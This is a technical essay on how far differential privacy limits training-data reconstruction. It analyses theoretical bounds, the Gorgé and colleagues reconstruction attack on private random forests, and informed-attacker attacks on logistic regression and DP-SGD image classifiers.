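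The theorem uses the baseline for the guess the attacker actually makes, whereas Balle and colleagues use the baseline for the best possible fixed guess. This difference matters for unusual patients. If the attacker submits 100 rows with eight "yes" answers each, the chance that a given patient has one of them is about 5 in 10 million. Even at ε = 5, the attacker can expect fewer than 0.01 correct rows. So a high limit for the whole table doesn't mean that its rare records are at risk.

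The same effect makes common secrets hard to protect. Swanberg and colleagues calculate how small ε must be, with δ at $10^{-5}$, to keep an attacker's gain over the baseline below 5% of the largest possible gain. For a random nine-digit code, ε = 17.8 is enough. The limit falls to 2.37 for names in a collection of company emails and to 0.25 for nine-digit passwords chosen by people. These last two figures are for the most common name and password, which have the highest baselines.

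### Releases that reach the limit

Some differentially private procedures really do leak as much as the large bounds at ε = 10 allow. Swanberg and colleagues show that the bound for named patients is exact for randomised response, as long as no record is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as common as another. On the clinic's random table, randomised response would print a row next to each patient's name. The printed row would be the true one with probability 40.2%, and otherwise one of the 32,767 wrong ones, chosen at random. The true row is then $e^{10}$ times as likely as any particular wrong one, which is the most a replace-one guarantee of 10 allows. About 40 of the 100 printed rows would be correct.

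A procedure can do something similar with an unordered list. Suppose the clinic publishes 100 different rows, and makes each possible list $e^{\varepsilon}$ times more likely for every true row in it. (If two patients have the same row, the clinic adds a random one to keep the total at 100.) Swapping one patient changes the number of true rows in any list by at most one, so the procedure satisfies a replace-one guarantee of ε. Lists with many true rows are individually more likely, but there are far fewer of them. For random answers, the two effects balance at about 25 true rows for ε = 5 and 89 for ε = 10, compared with limits of 31 and 98.5. This isn't a practical way to publish a table, but it shows that a procedure can satisfy a guarantee of ε = 10 and still reveal most of a small table.

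### When δ is above zero

The single-record bound holds for every model the clinic might publish when δ = 0, but most private neural networks have δ > 0. A few possible models may then reveal a record completely, and the bound fails for those. Swanberg and colleagues follow Steinke and colleagues in counting every such failure as a recovered record. The probability of recovering at least $v$ patients is then at most the coin-flip probability, averaged over possible models, plus $n\delta$.

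With 100 patients and δ = $10^{-5}$, the extra term $n\delta$ is 0.001. With δ = 0.01 it is 1, and the bound is useless, as it should be, because a δ that large permits publishing one of the 100 rows at random. For a million patients, even δ = $10^{-5}$ would be far too large. The $n\delta$ term is also much larger than the very small probabilities, so the $3 \times 10^{-40}$ for the whole named table holds only if δ is exactly zero.

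A single pair (ε, δ) is also a crude summary of most noise. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe a procedure by how hard it is to test for one person's record. Any test for Anna's presence has a false-positive rate, how often it reports her when she is absent, and a false-negative rate, how often it misses her when she is there. A procedure satisfies $f$-differential privacy ($f$-DP) if, for every pair of tables that differ in one record, no test with a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ has a false-negative rate below $f(\alpha)$. An (ε, δ) guarantee is the special case

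$$f(\alpha) = \max\{0,\; 1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\; e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\alpha)\}.$$

An $f$-DP guarantee is equivalent to a family of (ε, δ) guarantees that all hold at the same time. With Gaussian noise, for example, a small ε holds with a fairly large δ, and a large ε with a tiny δ. Swanberg and colleagues extend their theorem to $f$-DP, so the analyst can use whichever pair gives the lowest limit. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) also models the training procedure with $f$-DP, and reports, from a single run, tight lower bounds on the privacy loss.

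Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use $f$-DP for an attacker who knows every record except one. They prove a single bound for three attacks, which are attribute inference, reconstruction of the record, and finding a description that fits only that person:

$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline}).$$

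This is because a guess about Anna works like a test of whether the clinic trained on her record. The baseline is the highest rate at which a guess could match her if the clinic had trained the model without her, so it serves as the false-positive rate. The success rate is how often the guess matches when the clinic did use her record, which is the true-positive rate. The function $f$ limits the success rate in terms of the baseline.

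Kulynych and colleagues apply the bound to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has an ε of 10.6 at δ = $10^{-10}$. A standard calculation allows an attacker to gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline, and an older method based on a variant of differential privacy allows 73. Their bound allows 52 points for the worst possible baseline, and far less for an attacker guessing a rare disease. Because their bound is more accurate, a developer can also add less noise for the same risk. In a text-classification task with the gain limited to 15 points, this raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. They warn that an organisation could make its risk look small by choosing an unrealistically low baseline.

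For a single record, Swanberg and colleagues report substantially tighter bounds than these. Kulynych and colleagues' formula works directly with an add/remove guarantee, without doubling ε first. Suppose the clinic has an add/remove ε of 5 and the answers are random. Doubling ε to 10 and using the odds formula limits an attacker's chance of recovering Anna's record to 40%, while Kulynych and colleagues' formula limits it to 0.45%. Expected numbers of correct records add up, so their formula also works for a list of 100 rows if the records are independent. The attacker can then expect at most 45 correct records, compared with 98.5 after doubling.

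### Does differential privacy protect a whole dataset?

Gorgé and colleagues write that differential privacy "does not (at least directly) provide theoretical protection against dataset reconstruction attacks". The definition covers only one record at a time, but it extends to groups, a property called group privacy. Replacing one patient's record changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so replacing two, one after the other, changes it by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. For $k$ patients the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

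For the clinic's whole table at ε = 1, the factor is $e^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{43}$. There are $2^{1500}$ possible tables, about $10^{451}$, so if the answers are random, multiplying the chance of guessing the table by this factor still leaves it at about $10^{-408}$. Each extra patient multiplies the factor by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and the number of possible tables by 32,768. Group privacy therefore rules out recovery of the full named table as long as $e^{\varepsilon}$ is below 32,768, which means ε below about 10.4. The threshold falls to about 6.8 if the attacker doesn't have to put the rows in the right order, because 100 rows can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways.

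The same extension to groups limits how private a useful release can be. De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, starts with many databases whose true answers to a query are far apart. If the noise were small, the published answer would be likely under one database and very unlikely under most of the others. Group privacy rules out so large a difference unless the databases differ in many records, so a procedure with a small ε has to add a minimum amount of noise.

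Limits on information lead to a similar conclusion. The information a model carries about the table is the average reduction in an attacker's uncertainty. Under ε-differential privacy, it totals at most ε/ln 2 ≈ 1.44ε bits per record. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) quotes an earlier cap on the total that is three times as large. Both caps limit an average, but *Constructing Privacy Channels from Information Channels* (2019) shows that the definition of differential privacy is equivalent to a cap on the most that any single output can reveal about a record, if the attacker's beliefs about the records are independent. For small ε and independent records, Bun and Steinke proved a much lower limit on the average in 2016, $\varepsilon^2/2$ nats ($0.72\varepsilon^2$ bits) per record.

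At ε = 1, then, the model carries at most 72 of the 1,500 bits in a random table. That is enough to limit the reconstruction error, which the coin-flip theorem doesn't cover. A guessed table in which a share $x$ of the answers is wrong still carries $1 - h(x)$ bits about each true answer, where

$$h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

The evaluator who pairs the guesses with patients supplies the order of the rows, which adds up to 525 bits of information. So $1{,}500 \times (1 - h(x))$ can't be more than 72 + 525, and the average error $x$ must be at least about 15%. At ε = 5 the minimum error is only 2.5%, and at ε = 10 this calculation gives no minimum.

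Gorgé and colleagues' statement is too strong. Differential privacy with a small ε does give a whole dataset of independent records quantifiable protection. But that protection weakens quickly as ε grows, and their experiments go up to ε = 30 under add/remove accounting. At an add/remove ε of 10, the guarantee doesn't rule out an attacker recovering essentially every record of 15 random bits. The records they attacked have 15 to 22 yes/no attributes, which are more predictable than random bits. At the larger values of ε, they are right in practice that the formal guarantee doesn't prevent reconstruction.

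Longer records are harder to reconstruct exactly. An attacker has about a $10^{-30}$ chance of guessing a random 100-bit record without the model, and even ε = 30 raises that chance to at most about $10^{-17}$. This partly explains why private neural networks trained on images can resist reconstruction at privacy budgets that would be useless for a table of short records.

De proves that the cap on total information becomes much weaker under (ε, δ)-differential privacy when δ is above zero, even if δ is negligible compared with the size of the database. The coin-flip theorem, with its extra $n\delta$, is therefore more useful for DP-SGD when the records are independent.

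### When records are correlated

The bounds on recovered records all assume that the attacker's beliefs about different patients are independent. Swanberg and colleagues call this a basic requirement of differential privacy itself, because otherwise one person's data can reveal more than the noise was meant to allow.

Suppose ten members of a household are in a study of an infectious disease, and the attacker knows that either all of them caught it or none did, with equal probability. The attacker also knows everyone else's result. The study publishes the number of infected people with noise that averages one person, which gives ε = 1. The two possible totals differ by ten, so the attacker can guess the right one 99.7% of the time. The release still satisfies ε = 1, and group privacy still holds, with a permitted factor of $e^{10}$ for ten records. But the 73% bound for a single independent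 record doesn't apply, because the household's records depend on each other.

Correlations can also come from what the attacker doesn't know. Suppose they think the smoking rate among the clinic's patients is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The clinic publishes the number of smokers with ε = 0.1. The noise changes the count by about ten patients on average, but the count is still almost certain to show which rate is right. The attacker can now guess Anna's answer correctly about 89% of the time, up from 50%, although the odds formula at ε = 0.1 seems to allow only 52.5%. To the attacker, the patients' answers were not independent, because each one was evidence about the rate and so about all the others. Anna's own answer barely affected the count, and the attacker would have made the same guess if the clinic had left her out. This is distributional inference, which differential privacy isn't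 meant to prevent.

The bounds measure what a model reveals about these particular patients only if the baseline comes from an attacker who already knows the population well. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues address the same problem by subtracting the attacker's success on a new person from the same population.

Correlation between records is a particular problem in text. Kulynych and colleagues point out that someone's details can appear in many documents, so developers often can't define what adding or removing one person would mean, and they protect single documents instead. If 20 documents mention Anna and the guarantee is ε = 1 per document, her guarantee weakens to ε = 20.

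## Can a differentially private random forest be turned back into its training set?

At ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker to recover nearly a whole table of short records, but a real private model may leak far less than that. Gorgé and colleagues measured the leak for random forests by training private forests on 100 people at a time, giving the forests to an attacker who knew none of the records, and comparing the attacker's guess with the real table. In the setting they examined row by row, the attack got at most 73 of the 100 rows exactly right on one dataset and about 16 on the other two. It never recovered a whole table.

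### How the private forest is built

Training an ordinary decision tree uses the data at every level to choose the question that best separates the classes. In a private tree, each of these choices would use up privacy budget. The forests in these experiments avoid this by following a 2012 design by Jagannathan and colleagues that picks every question at random. The clinic's first tree might have questions about diabetes, then age, then smoking, whoever the patients were. Only the counting step uses the data, and therefore the budget.

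Every tree sorts all 100 patients into its leaves. In each leaf, the clinic counts how many patients came back within a year and how many didn't, adds Laplace noise to both counts, and rounds them to whole numbers. With $T$ trees and a total budget of ε, each tree gets ε/$T$, and the noise on each count has scale $T$/ε. Adding or removing Anna changes one count per tree by 1, so the total budget is ε under the add/remove definition. Under replace-one, the same forest has a budget of 2ε.

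Asking random questions reduces accuracy little on tables this small. With ten trees of depth 5 and a loose privacy budget of 30, the private forests correctly classified 77% of new people in Adult (US census records), 65% in COMPAS (criminal records) and 78% in Default of Credit Card Clients. Ordinary scikit-learn forests of the same size got 78%, 63% and 78%.

At ε = 5, split equally among ten trees, each tree gets 0.5, so the noise has scale 2 and an average size of 2. A tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves with two counts each, or 64 counts per tree and 640 in the forest. With 100 patients spread over 64 counts, the average true count is about 1.6, which is smaller than the average noise. A true count of 1 can easily come out as 4 or −2. Anna adds 1 to only ten of the 640 counts.

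Adding up leaf counts doesn't remove the noise either. If a tree's first question is about smoking, the 32 counts on the smokers' side add up to the number of smokers plus noise with a standard deviation of 16. If an attacker gets a total of 37, the true number of smokers could easily be 25 or 50.

### Guessing the noise along with the table

DRAFT, the attack that Ferry and colleagues built for forests without noise, looks for a table whose rows add up to every stored count exactly. With noisy counts there is usually no such table. A tree's counts may add up to 131 when the clinic has 100 patients, and some of them may be negative. Gorgé and colleagues therefore make the true counts unknowns too. The attacker has the forest with its noisy counts, and knows the privacy budget and how the clinic added the noise. In the main experiments they also know that there are 100 records, although a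 variant of the attack works without that. The attack keeps DRAFT's blank table and its rules linking each row to the leaves it reaches, and then

1. adds an unknown true count for every leaf and class, which can't be negative and must lie within a set distance of the published count (24 either way in the example above, which almost always covers the real noise),
2. requires the rows in each leaf to add up to these guessed counts instead of the published ones, and the guessed counts in each tree to add up to 100,
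3. searches for the table that makes the published counts most likely.

The last step uses the known shape of the noise. If $n^*_{tvc}$ is the published count for tree $t$, leaf $v$ and class $c$, $n_{tvc}$ is the guessed true count, and $p_l$ is the probability that the noise comes to $l$ after rounding, the attack maximises

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\sum_{c} \log p_{\,n^*_{tvc} - n_{tvc}}.$$

With Laplace noise, each extra unit of noise multiplies the probability of an outcome by about the same factor, $e^{-0.5}$ (about 0.61) in the example. The best table is therefore roughly the one with the smallest total gap between its counts and the published counts.

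That table may differ from the true one. In the earlier example of Anna, Ben, Carla and David, the clinic might publish two small trees that store one count per leaf.

| Tree | Leaf | True count | Published count | Attack's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smokers | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | non-smokers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | smokers over 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | smokers under 65 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | non-smokers over 65 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
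| 2 | non-smokers under 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true table requires noise that adds up to 4 across the six leaves. Replacing Ben, the smoker under 65, with a second non-smoker over 65 gives a table that requires only 2, less than any other table of four people. The attack therefore returns this table. Three of its four rows are right, but the attacker can't tell which three.

A larger forest constrains the reconstruction more, because the same 100 rows have to fit all ten trees at once. A row that fits the noise in one tree tends to fit the others badly. Statistical agencies use the same principle to make private statistics more accurate, by adjusting noisy totals until they are consistent with each other. Gorgé and colleagues describe their attack as an adversarial version of that adjustment.

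The solver usually finds a consistent table quickly. For ten depth-5 trees at ε = 5, it took about 40 to 45 seconds, then spent the rest of a two-hour limit improving the table. For 30 trees of depth 7 at ε = 0.1, it found nothing within the limit. The solver often can't prove that its final table is the best one, so the published errors may overstate how hard reconstruction is. With ten hours and more processors, the error at ε = 5 fell from 6.2% to 5.7% on COMPAS and from 16.0% to 15.2% on the credit data, and stayed the same on Adult.

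### What the attack recovered

Gorgé and colleagues sampled 100 records at a time from each of the three datasets and trained forests of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 trees, with depths of 3, 5 and 7 and six privacy budgets from 0.1 to 30. They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 1,350 forests. The table gives the results for ten trees of depth 5, from the September 2025 version of the paper. The "exact" columns show the exact-match rate.

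| ε | COMPAS error | COMPAS exact | Adult error | Adult exact | Credit error | Credit exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.4% | 1.0% | 29.1% | 0% | 31.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 13.2% | 22.0% | 19.9% | 2.2% | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 51.6% | 12.2% | 6.6% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 62.4% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| 20 | 3.1% | 71.6% | 9.0% | 16.2% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| 30 | 2.8% | 72.8% | 8.8% | 14.6% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
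| Random guessing | 21% | | 25% | | 26% | |

COMPAS is by far the easiest target. Its records have 15 yes/no columns built from only seven original attributes, so a path of five splits tests a good part of a person's row. The credit records have 22 columns, and the attack reconstructs only about one row in ten perfectly even at ε = 30, where the forest has hardly any noise. The trees are the limit at that budget, because ten random trees of depth 5 don't have enough splits to determine all 22 values.

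At ε = 0.1 the attack does worse than random guessing on all three datasets. The noise on each count then has an average magnitude of 100, as large as the number of rows in the whole table. Every leaf with a large positive count is an equally good place to put another patient, so the solver has almost no basis for choosing one table over another. The attack probably does worse than random because the solver's table contains many repeated rows, while a random table has varied rows that are easier to match to real people.

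Even at ε = 30 on COMPAS, the worst-recovered person in each table had on average 24% of their answers wrong. Full training-set reconstruction, meaning recovery of every record, did not happen in any of these settings. Partial reconstruction could still do harm, because an attacker who gets half the rows right has many people's criminal records, though without names and without knowing which rows are correct.

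### Why more trees can help or hurt

Each extra tree gives the attacker more constraints, but with a fixed privacy budget it also makes all the counts noisier. An earlier version of the paper reports the errors for every forest size. The table shows its figures for COMPAS at depth 5 and ε = 5. The error for ten trees (7%) is slightly higher there than in the later version.

| Trees | Noise scale per count | Information about one record, at most | Reconstruction error |
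|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.8 bits | 18% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.7 bits | 8% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 bits | 7% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.8 bits | 11% |
| 30 | 6 | 0.6 bits | 25% |

The third column explains why the error goes back up. Suppose the attacker knows every patient except Anna. Her record shifts one count by 1 in each tree, and the information this carries is at most the relative entropy between the noisy counts with her and without her, a standard measure of how easy two distributions are to tell apart. For Laplace noise, over $T$ trees, it is

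$$\varepsilon - T\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon/T}) \text{ nats},$$

and dividing by ln 2 gives bits. For a fixed ε this always falls as $T$ grows. Splitting a budget of 5 across 30 trees leaves about a tenth of the information that one tree would carry.

A single tree is still a poor target. It may reveal nearly 6 bits about each patient, but these cover only the five questions on that patient's path, and the attacker has to guess the patient's other attributes. Attacks work best on forests with enough trees to cover most of the attributes but few enough to keep the noise down, which in these experiments meant around five to ten trees.

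Tree depth involves a similar tradeoff. A tree of depth 7 has 256 counts, so the average true count is 0.4. In the earlier version's COMPAS results at ε = 5, increasing the depth from 3 to 7 cut the error from 10% to 7% in forests of five trees but raised it from 10% to 15% in forests of 20.

So ε alone doesn't determine how much a forest leaks. A clinic with a total budget of 5 gets the same formal guarantee whether it trains one tree, ten or thirty. Gorgé and colleagues stress this, and it seems to me the most useful practical finding in the paper.

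### Common patients are easier to recover

Gorgé and colleagues used isolation forests to split each table into typical and unusual records. An isolation forest cuts up the data at random and labels a record as unusual if a few cuts separate it from the rest. For ten depth-5 trees at ε = 5, the attack recovered 71% of the typical COMPAS records exactly and 28% of the unusual ones. The figures were 9.7% and 2.0% on Adult, and 8.6% and 0.8% on the credit data. Membership inference against models without noise shows the opposite pattern, with unusual records the most exposed.

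The attack is best at recovering rows that several people share, because differential privacy hides a group's contribution much less well than one person's. One unusual patient raises ten counts by 1 each, which is less than the average noise of 2. Five patients with identical answers raise the same ten counts by 5 each, which stands out from the noise.

At ε = 0.1 the pattern reverses slightly, and unusual records have the lower error on all three datasets. The guessed table is mostly noise, and its odd rows happen to be slightly closer to unusual records than to typical ones.

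### Is the guess about these people or about people in general?

Beating random guessing is weak evidence of a leak, so the September 2025 version of the paper adds a comparison with 100 fresh tables. For one forest of ten depth-5 trees trained on Adult at ε = 1, a fresh table had an 11.4% chance of being at least as close to the reconstruction as the real training table. At ε = 30 the estimated chance was $10^{-7}$. The reconstruction error for such forests at ε = 1 was 19.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing, but most of that improvement came from learning what census records generally look like. For every forest, the paper considers a leak likely when the chance is 5% or less. Forests of ten depth-5 trees did not meet that threshold at ε = 1 but mostly did at ε = 5 and above, while some other shapes of forest met it at ε = 1.

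The figure of $10^{-7}$ is not very reliable, because it comes from a point 5.2 standard deviations below the mean of the fitted bell curve, and a sample of 100 rarely reaches much beyond 2.5. From the samples, we can conclude only that the chance is below about 1%. The 5% threshold is hardly affected, because it lies well inside the range that the samples cover, and the curves fit the measured errors closely there.

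Near the threshold the test errs in the other direction. Gorgé and colleagues report the average of this probability over five runs. If an attack had learned nothing specific to its training set, each run's probability would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of five independent runs would be below 5% only about once in 120,000 attempts and below 20% less than once in 100. Averages of 10% or so, which they treat as a possible moderate leak, are therefore fairly strong evidence that the attack learned something about the people in the table. A non-significant result at ε = 1 doesn't show that nothing leaked.

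A statistically significant difference can also be small, since a guess can be reliably closer to the real table than to fresh ones but only by a little. To measure the size of the difference, Gorgé and colleagues considered comparing the attack with a guesser who knows the whole population, but decided against it. They argue that their attacker doesn't know the population and the attack recovers only part of that knowledge, so subtracting one from the other would mix up two things. That is a fair objection to a simple subtraction. But they ran the test only on the error, not on exact matches, so it is still unclear how many of the exactly recovered rows the attack would also have matched in a fresh table.

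### Do 22 exact matches at ε = 1 strain the guarantee?

The exact recovery of 22% of COMPAS records at ε = 1 looks like the hardest result to reconcile with differential privacy. If the records were random 15-bit strings, the guarantee would limit an attacker to about one match in 100 at this ε, or two in 100 after converting to replace-one.

COMPAS records are far from random, however, so the attacker's success rate without the model matters. Under replace-one the forest's budget is at most 2, so the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A 22% success rate means odds of 0.28, and dividing by 7.4 gives 0.038, or a probability of about 4%. The 22 matches are therefore within the guarantee if a person's row had at least a 4% chance of appearing in the right place in the attacker's list without the model. That is easy to believe, because the records have only seven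 original attributes, most of them in coarse categories.

The noise in these forests supports a stronger statement, because ten separate doses of noise protect people better on average than the total of ε = 1 suggests. Compare the attack on the real forest with the same attack on a forest trained without Anna. By the formula for the information about one record, the relative entropy between the two forests is $1 - 10(1 - e^{-0.1}) \approx 0.048$ nats. No calculation on the forest can increase that. If the attack matches Anna's row with probability $q$ when she is in the table and $p$ when she isn't, then

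$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le 0.048.$$

The same inequality holds for the averages over all 100 people, so with $q = 0.22$, $p$ must be at least 0.11. If the developer had left out each person in turn, the attack would still have matched that person's row at least 11% of the time on average. At most about 11 of the 22 matches can therefore be due to the matched person's own record, and the rest come from the other people in the table.

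At ε = 5 the same calculation allows a much larger leak. The relative entropy is about 1.07 nats, so a success rate of 51.6% requires a baseline of only about 3.4%. Nearly all of the 52 matches could depend on the matched people's own records, though the bias toward typical records suggests that many don't.

An attacker who already knew the population well would gain little from the forest at ε = 1. If the records are independent, the whole forest reveals at most 0.07 bits about each one, or 7 bits about all 100 people together. At ε = 5, the limit for all 100 is 154 bits. The attack in the paper starts with no knowledge of the population, so much of its apparent success at small ε comes from learning what a well-informed attacker would already know.

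### Does resisting the attack make a forest useless?

The paper's abstract states that the only forests fully robust to the attack predict no better than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. But in the paper's results, a few forests gave the attacker no advantage and were still more accurate than a constant classifier. Most of these had a single tree. In the earlier version's table, the attack on single trees of depth 3 did worse than random guessing on COMPAS and the credit data at every privacy budget. Vidal and Ferry (2026), two of the paper's four authors, soften the claim in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, writing that leaks disappear only when predictive utility is "nearly trivial".

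One problem with this trade-off is that the paper counts any error below random guessing as an advantage for the attacker. A forest that predicts well must contain real information about the population, which is enough to beat random guessing, so a useful forest could hardly look safe on this measure. The fresh-sample test would be a better measure, and by that test some forests at ε = 1 showed no clear sign of a leak.

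The other problem is that the comparison uses accuracy on the training records. For ten depth-5 trees at ε = 5, training accuracy was 82% on Adult and 86% on the credit data, but accuracy on new people was 77% and 78%. Always predicting the more common class would do nearly as well, because about 76% of the people in Adult earn less than the 50,000-dollar cut-off and about 78% of the credit card clients didn't default. The forest clearly beat that baseline only on COMPAS, where the two classes are closer to even. Ordinary forests trained on the same 100 records did no better on new people, so the noise isn't the cause. With so few records, the experiment is better evidence of how much a forest leaks than of how much a useful forest would have to leak.

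The earlier version concluded that a private model can end up "leaking a significant portion of its training data". The September 2025 version changed this to "providing significant information regarding its training dataset". The newer wording fits the evidence better, because information about a dataset may be information about the population it was drawn from.

### Other kinds of private forest

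These results all concern one way of building a private forest, and other designs give an attacker different information. If each of ten trees trains on its own ten patients, every tree can use the full privacy budget, but its counts are tiny, and an attacker can't combine trees because they have no patients in common. IBM's diffprivlib library publishes only a noisy majority class for each leaf, without counts. Gorgé and colleagues say their attack would need a new objective and extra unknowns to handle such a forest. They also point out that the missing counts make the forest harder to audit, for example to check whether its stated probabilities are right.

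Lebeda, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Lumberjack*, grow large random trees and then prune them with a private procedure that keeps only the branches containing enough people. They report consistently better accuracy than earlier private forests at practical privacy budgets. If so, a developer might get a useful forest at a budget small enough to prevent reconstruction.

Pruning could both hinder and help the attack. It removes the sparse leaves, which single out individuals, and in a table of 100 people most leaves would be sparse. But the surviving branches can be much longer than five questions, so each one describes a group of similar people in more detail. The attack on the older forests was already best at recovering rows that several people share, and long, well-populated branches would list such rows almost directly. How much that matters for the people in those groups depends on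 whether an outsider could have guessed the same row without the forest.

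## Can one missing record be recovered by an attacker who knows all the others?

The forest attack starts with no records, but most theory on reconstruction from private models concerns an informed attacker, who knows every record except one. In the clinic example, this attacker has the 99 records other than Anna's and subtracts their contribution to the model to find hers. If several records are unknown, the subtraction leaves a mixture of their contributions, so the attacks below recover single records, mostly images, rather than whole training sets.

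### Solving for the last record

For a linear model, the subtraction can be exact. Suppose the clinic trains a logistic regression, which gives each question a weight, adds up the weights for a patient's "yes" answers and converts the total into a probability of returning. A patient's prediction error is the predicted probability minus the true outcome (1 or 0). If training continues until the fit can't improve, the errors of all the smokers add up to zero, as do those of all the diabetics and those of everyone together.

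The attacker has the weights and 99 records, so they can add up the model's errors on those 99 patients. Suppose the errors sum to −0.4 over all the known patients, −0.4 over the smokers, 0 over the diabetics and −0.4 over the patients above 65. Anna's error has to bring the overall sum to zero, so it is +0.4. She must be a smoker and over 65, because those two sums also reach zero only if her error is included, and she can't have diabetes, because that sum is already zero. Her error is positive, so she didn't return.

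Balle and colleagues prove that this works for a broad family of models, including linear, ridge and logistic regression, as long as the model has a constant term and training reaches the exact optimum. The answers can be any numbers. The attacker needs no prior idea of what Anna's record looks like, and the attack works whether or not the model overfits.

If the clinic adds noise to the weights before publishing them, the balance is no longer exact. All 99 known errors shift a little, and the attacker can't separate the total shift from Anna's 0.4.

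### Training a network to undo training

Neural networks offer no such formula. Their training rarely ends at an exact optimum, and the result depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. Balle and colleagues therefore had the attacker learn the link between a training image and the final weights from examples. The attacker

1. collects thousands of images similar to the missing one,
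2. trains one copy of the target model for each of them, on the known records plus that image,
3. trains a second network, the reconstructor, to produce the added image from the copy's weights,
4. gives the reconstructor the weights of the real model.

They tested this on two small classifiers, one with about 8,000 parameters for MNIST digits and one with about 55,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker knew 10,000 training images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the average squared pixel error over 1,000 missing images. For comparison, its first row gives the error of the closest image the attacker already had.

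| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image already in the attacker's hands | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstructor, standard setting | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Only the model's answers to a few hundred images | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Target model uses ReLU activations | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Starting weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

In the standard setting, the reconstructions were much closer to the missing images than anything the attacker already had. The MNIST classifier was less than 1 percentage point more accurate on its training data than on new images, so overfitting doesn't explain the leak. The attack takes a lot of computation, though. The attacker had to train about 8,000 copies of the target model on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 to beat the comparison image, and the CIFAR-10 reconstructor had 226 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as its target.

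The attack also needs the network's starting weights. Without them it failed on both datasets, and training 5 million copies of the network on MNIST, 500 for each of 10,000 images, didn't help. An attacker knows the starting weights when a developer fine-tunes a public model, which is common.

Balle and colleagues then trained the classifiers with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise, at δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack failed even at large values of ε, where the noise barely reduced test accuracy. At small ε the reconstructor still produced convincing digits, but the wrong ones, so an attacker can't tell whether a reconstruction is correct by how realistic it looks.

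Their theory suggests why a large ε might be enough to protect the record. Suppose the attacker knows nothing about the missing record except that it is a vector of $d$ numbers with length at most 1. A fixed guess then lands within a distance $\eta$ of the record with probability at most $\eta^d$. For an MNIST image, where $d = 784$, this baseline is $2^{-784}$ at $\eta = 1/2$. Pure differential privacy multiplies the baseline by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so ε would have to reach about 540 before the guarantee stopped limiting the attacker's chance of success.

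### A stronger attack on DP-SGD

That attack failed because it was weak. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) gave the informed attacker every noisy gradient from training instead of only the finished model. DP-SGD's guarantee covers an attacker with this access. At each training step, the attacker subtracts the known records' clipped gradients from the noisy total. The attacker then searches for an image whose own gradients best match the remainders across all steps.

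Hayes and colleagues ran this attack on an MNIST classifier trained on 1,000 images and a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 500. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a large network pretrained on public photographs, with only its last layer trained privately. Both attacks targeted 1,000 missing images. At large ε, the gradient attack's error was orders of magnitude below the reconstructor's. The gradient attack started to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Both classifiers were already about 90% accurate at ε = 10, so they were useful over a wide range of budgets at which the attack failed.

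This attacker knew nothing about the missing image except its label and the range of valid pixel values. In a second experiment, Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker a list of candidates that included the missing record. At every step, the attacker takes the dot product of each candidate's gradient with the leftover, and it guesses the candidate with the highest total over all steps. The true candidate scores about $C^2$ per step when its gradient is clipped to length $C$, and an unrelated one scores about zero. Over $T$ steps, the true candidate's total grows in proportion to $T$, while the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

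They also proved a limit on what any attack can achieve. When every record takes part in every step, it is

$$\text{success} \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the baseline success, $\sigma$ is the noise level relative to the clipping length, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $x$. This is the same kind of bound as the formula based on $f$-differential privacy that Kulynych and colleagues later proved for several attacks at once.

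With ten equally likely candidates and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit on the attacker's success rate is about 16% for ε = 1 and 76% for ε = 10. The attack came very close to the limit on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, 10 and 100. At ε = 10 the classifier was 89% accurate, compared with 94% without noise. So the same useful model can prevent an attacker from reconstructing a photograph from scratch but still allow an attacker with ten candidates to pick the right one about three times in four. With 1,000 candidates, the limit at ε = 10 is about 14%.

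The attacker's knowledge of the other records matters a great deal. When Hayes and colleagues removed the subtraction, the attack became slightly weaker with four other training images. With 128 others, it did no better than picking at random from the list.

### Equal ε, unequal risk

In DP-SGD, the sampling rate $q$ is the probability that a given record takes part in a given step. Lowering $q$ uses less of the privacy budget, so the developer can add less noise and still report the same ε.

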